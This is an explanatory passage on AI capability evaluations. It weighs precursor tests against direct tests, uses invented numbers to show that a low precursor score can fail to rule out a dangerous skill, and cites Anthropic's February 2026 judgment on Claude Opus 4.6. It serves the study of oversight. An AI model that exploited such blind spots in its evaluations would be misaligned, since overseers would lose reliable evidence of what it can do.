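Precursor tests still have advantages that the alternatives lack. They need few enough resources to run on every checkpoint, and outside researchers can often use them without handling anything dangerous. They can also detect progress that the hard test misses. If three generations of a model score zero on a simulated attack but 20%, 45% and 70% on its component skills, only the precursor tests show the improvement. In cybersecurity and biology, a rise in individual skills has been a useful warning of this kind.

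The case against relying on early-warning tasks is mainly about low scores. Suppose testers examine 1,000 models, of which 200 have the hard skill. Of the 800 without it, 240 pass the precursor test and 560 fail. If skills usually arrive in the expected order, perhaps 180 of the 200 models with the hard skill also pass. Then only 20 of the 580 models that fail the precursor test (3.4%) have the hard skill.

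Now suppose targeted training makes reversals more common, so only 120 of the 200 pass. The hard skill is then present in 80 of the 640 models that fail, or 12.5%, nearly four times the earlier share. Among the models that pass, the share with the hard skill falls only from 43% to 33%. The numbers are invented, but they show why reversals weaken a low precursor score as evidence of safety more than they weaken a high score as a warning. A high score is still a good reason to start building safeguards, but a low one needs support from direct tests or a trained copy before a company treats it as evidence of safety.

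Anthropic weighs all the evidence, which allows for this but relies heavily on judgment. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.
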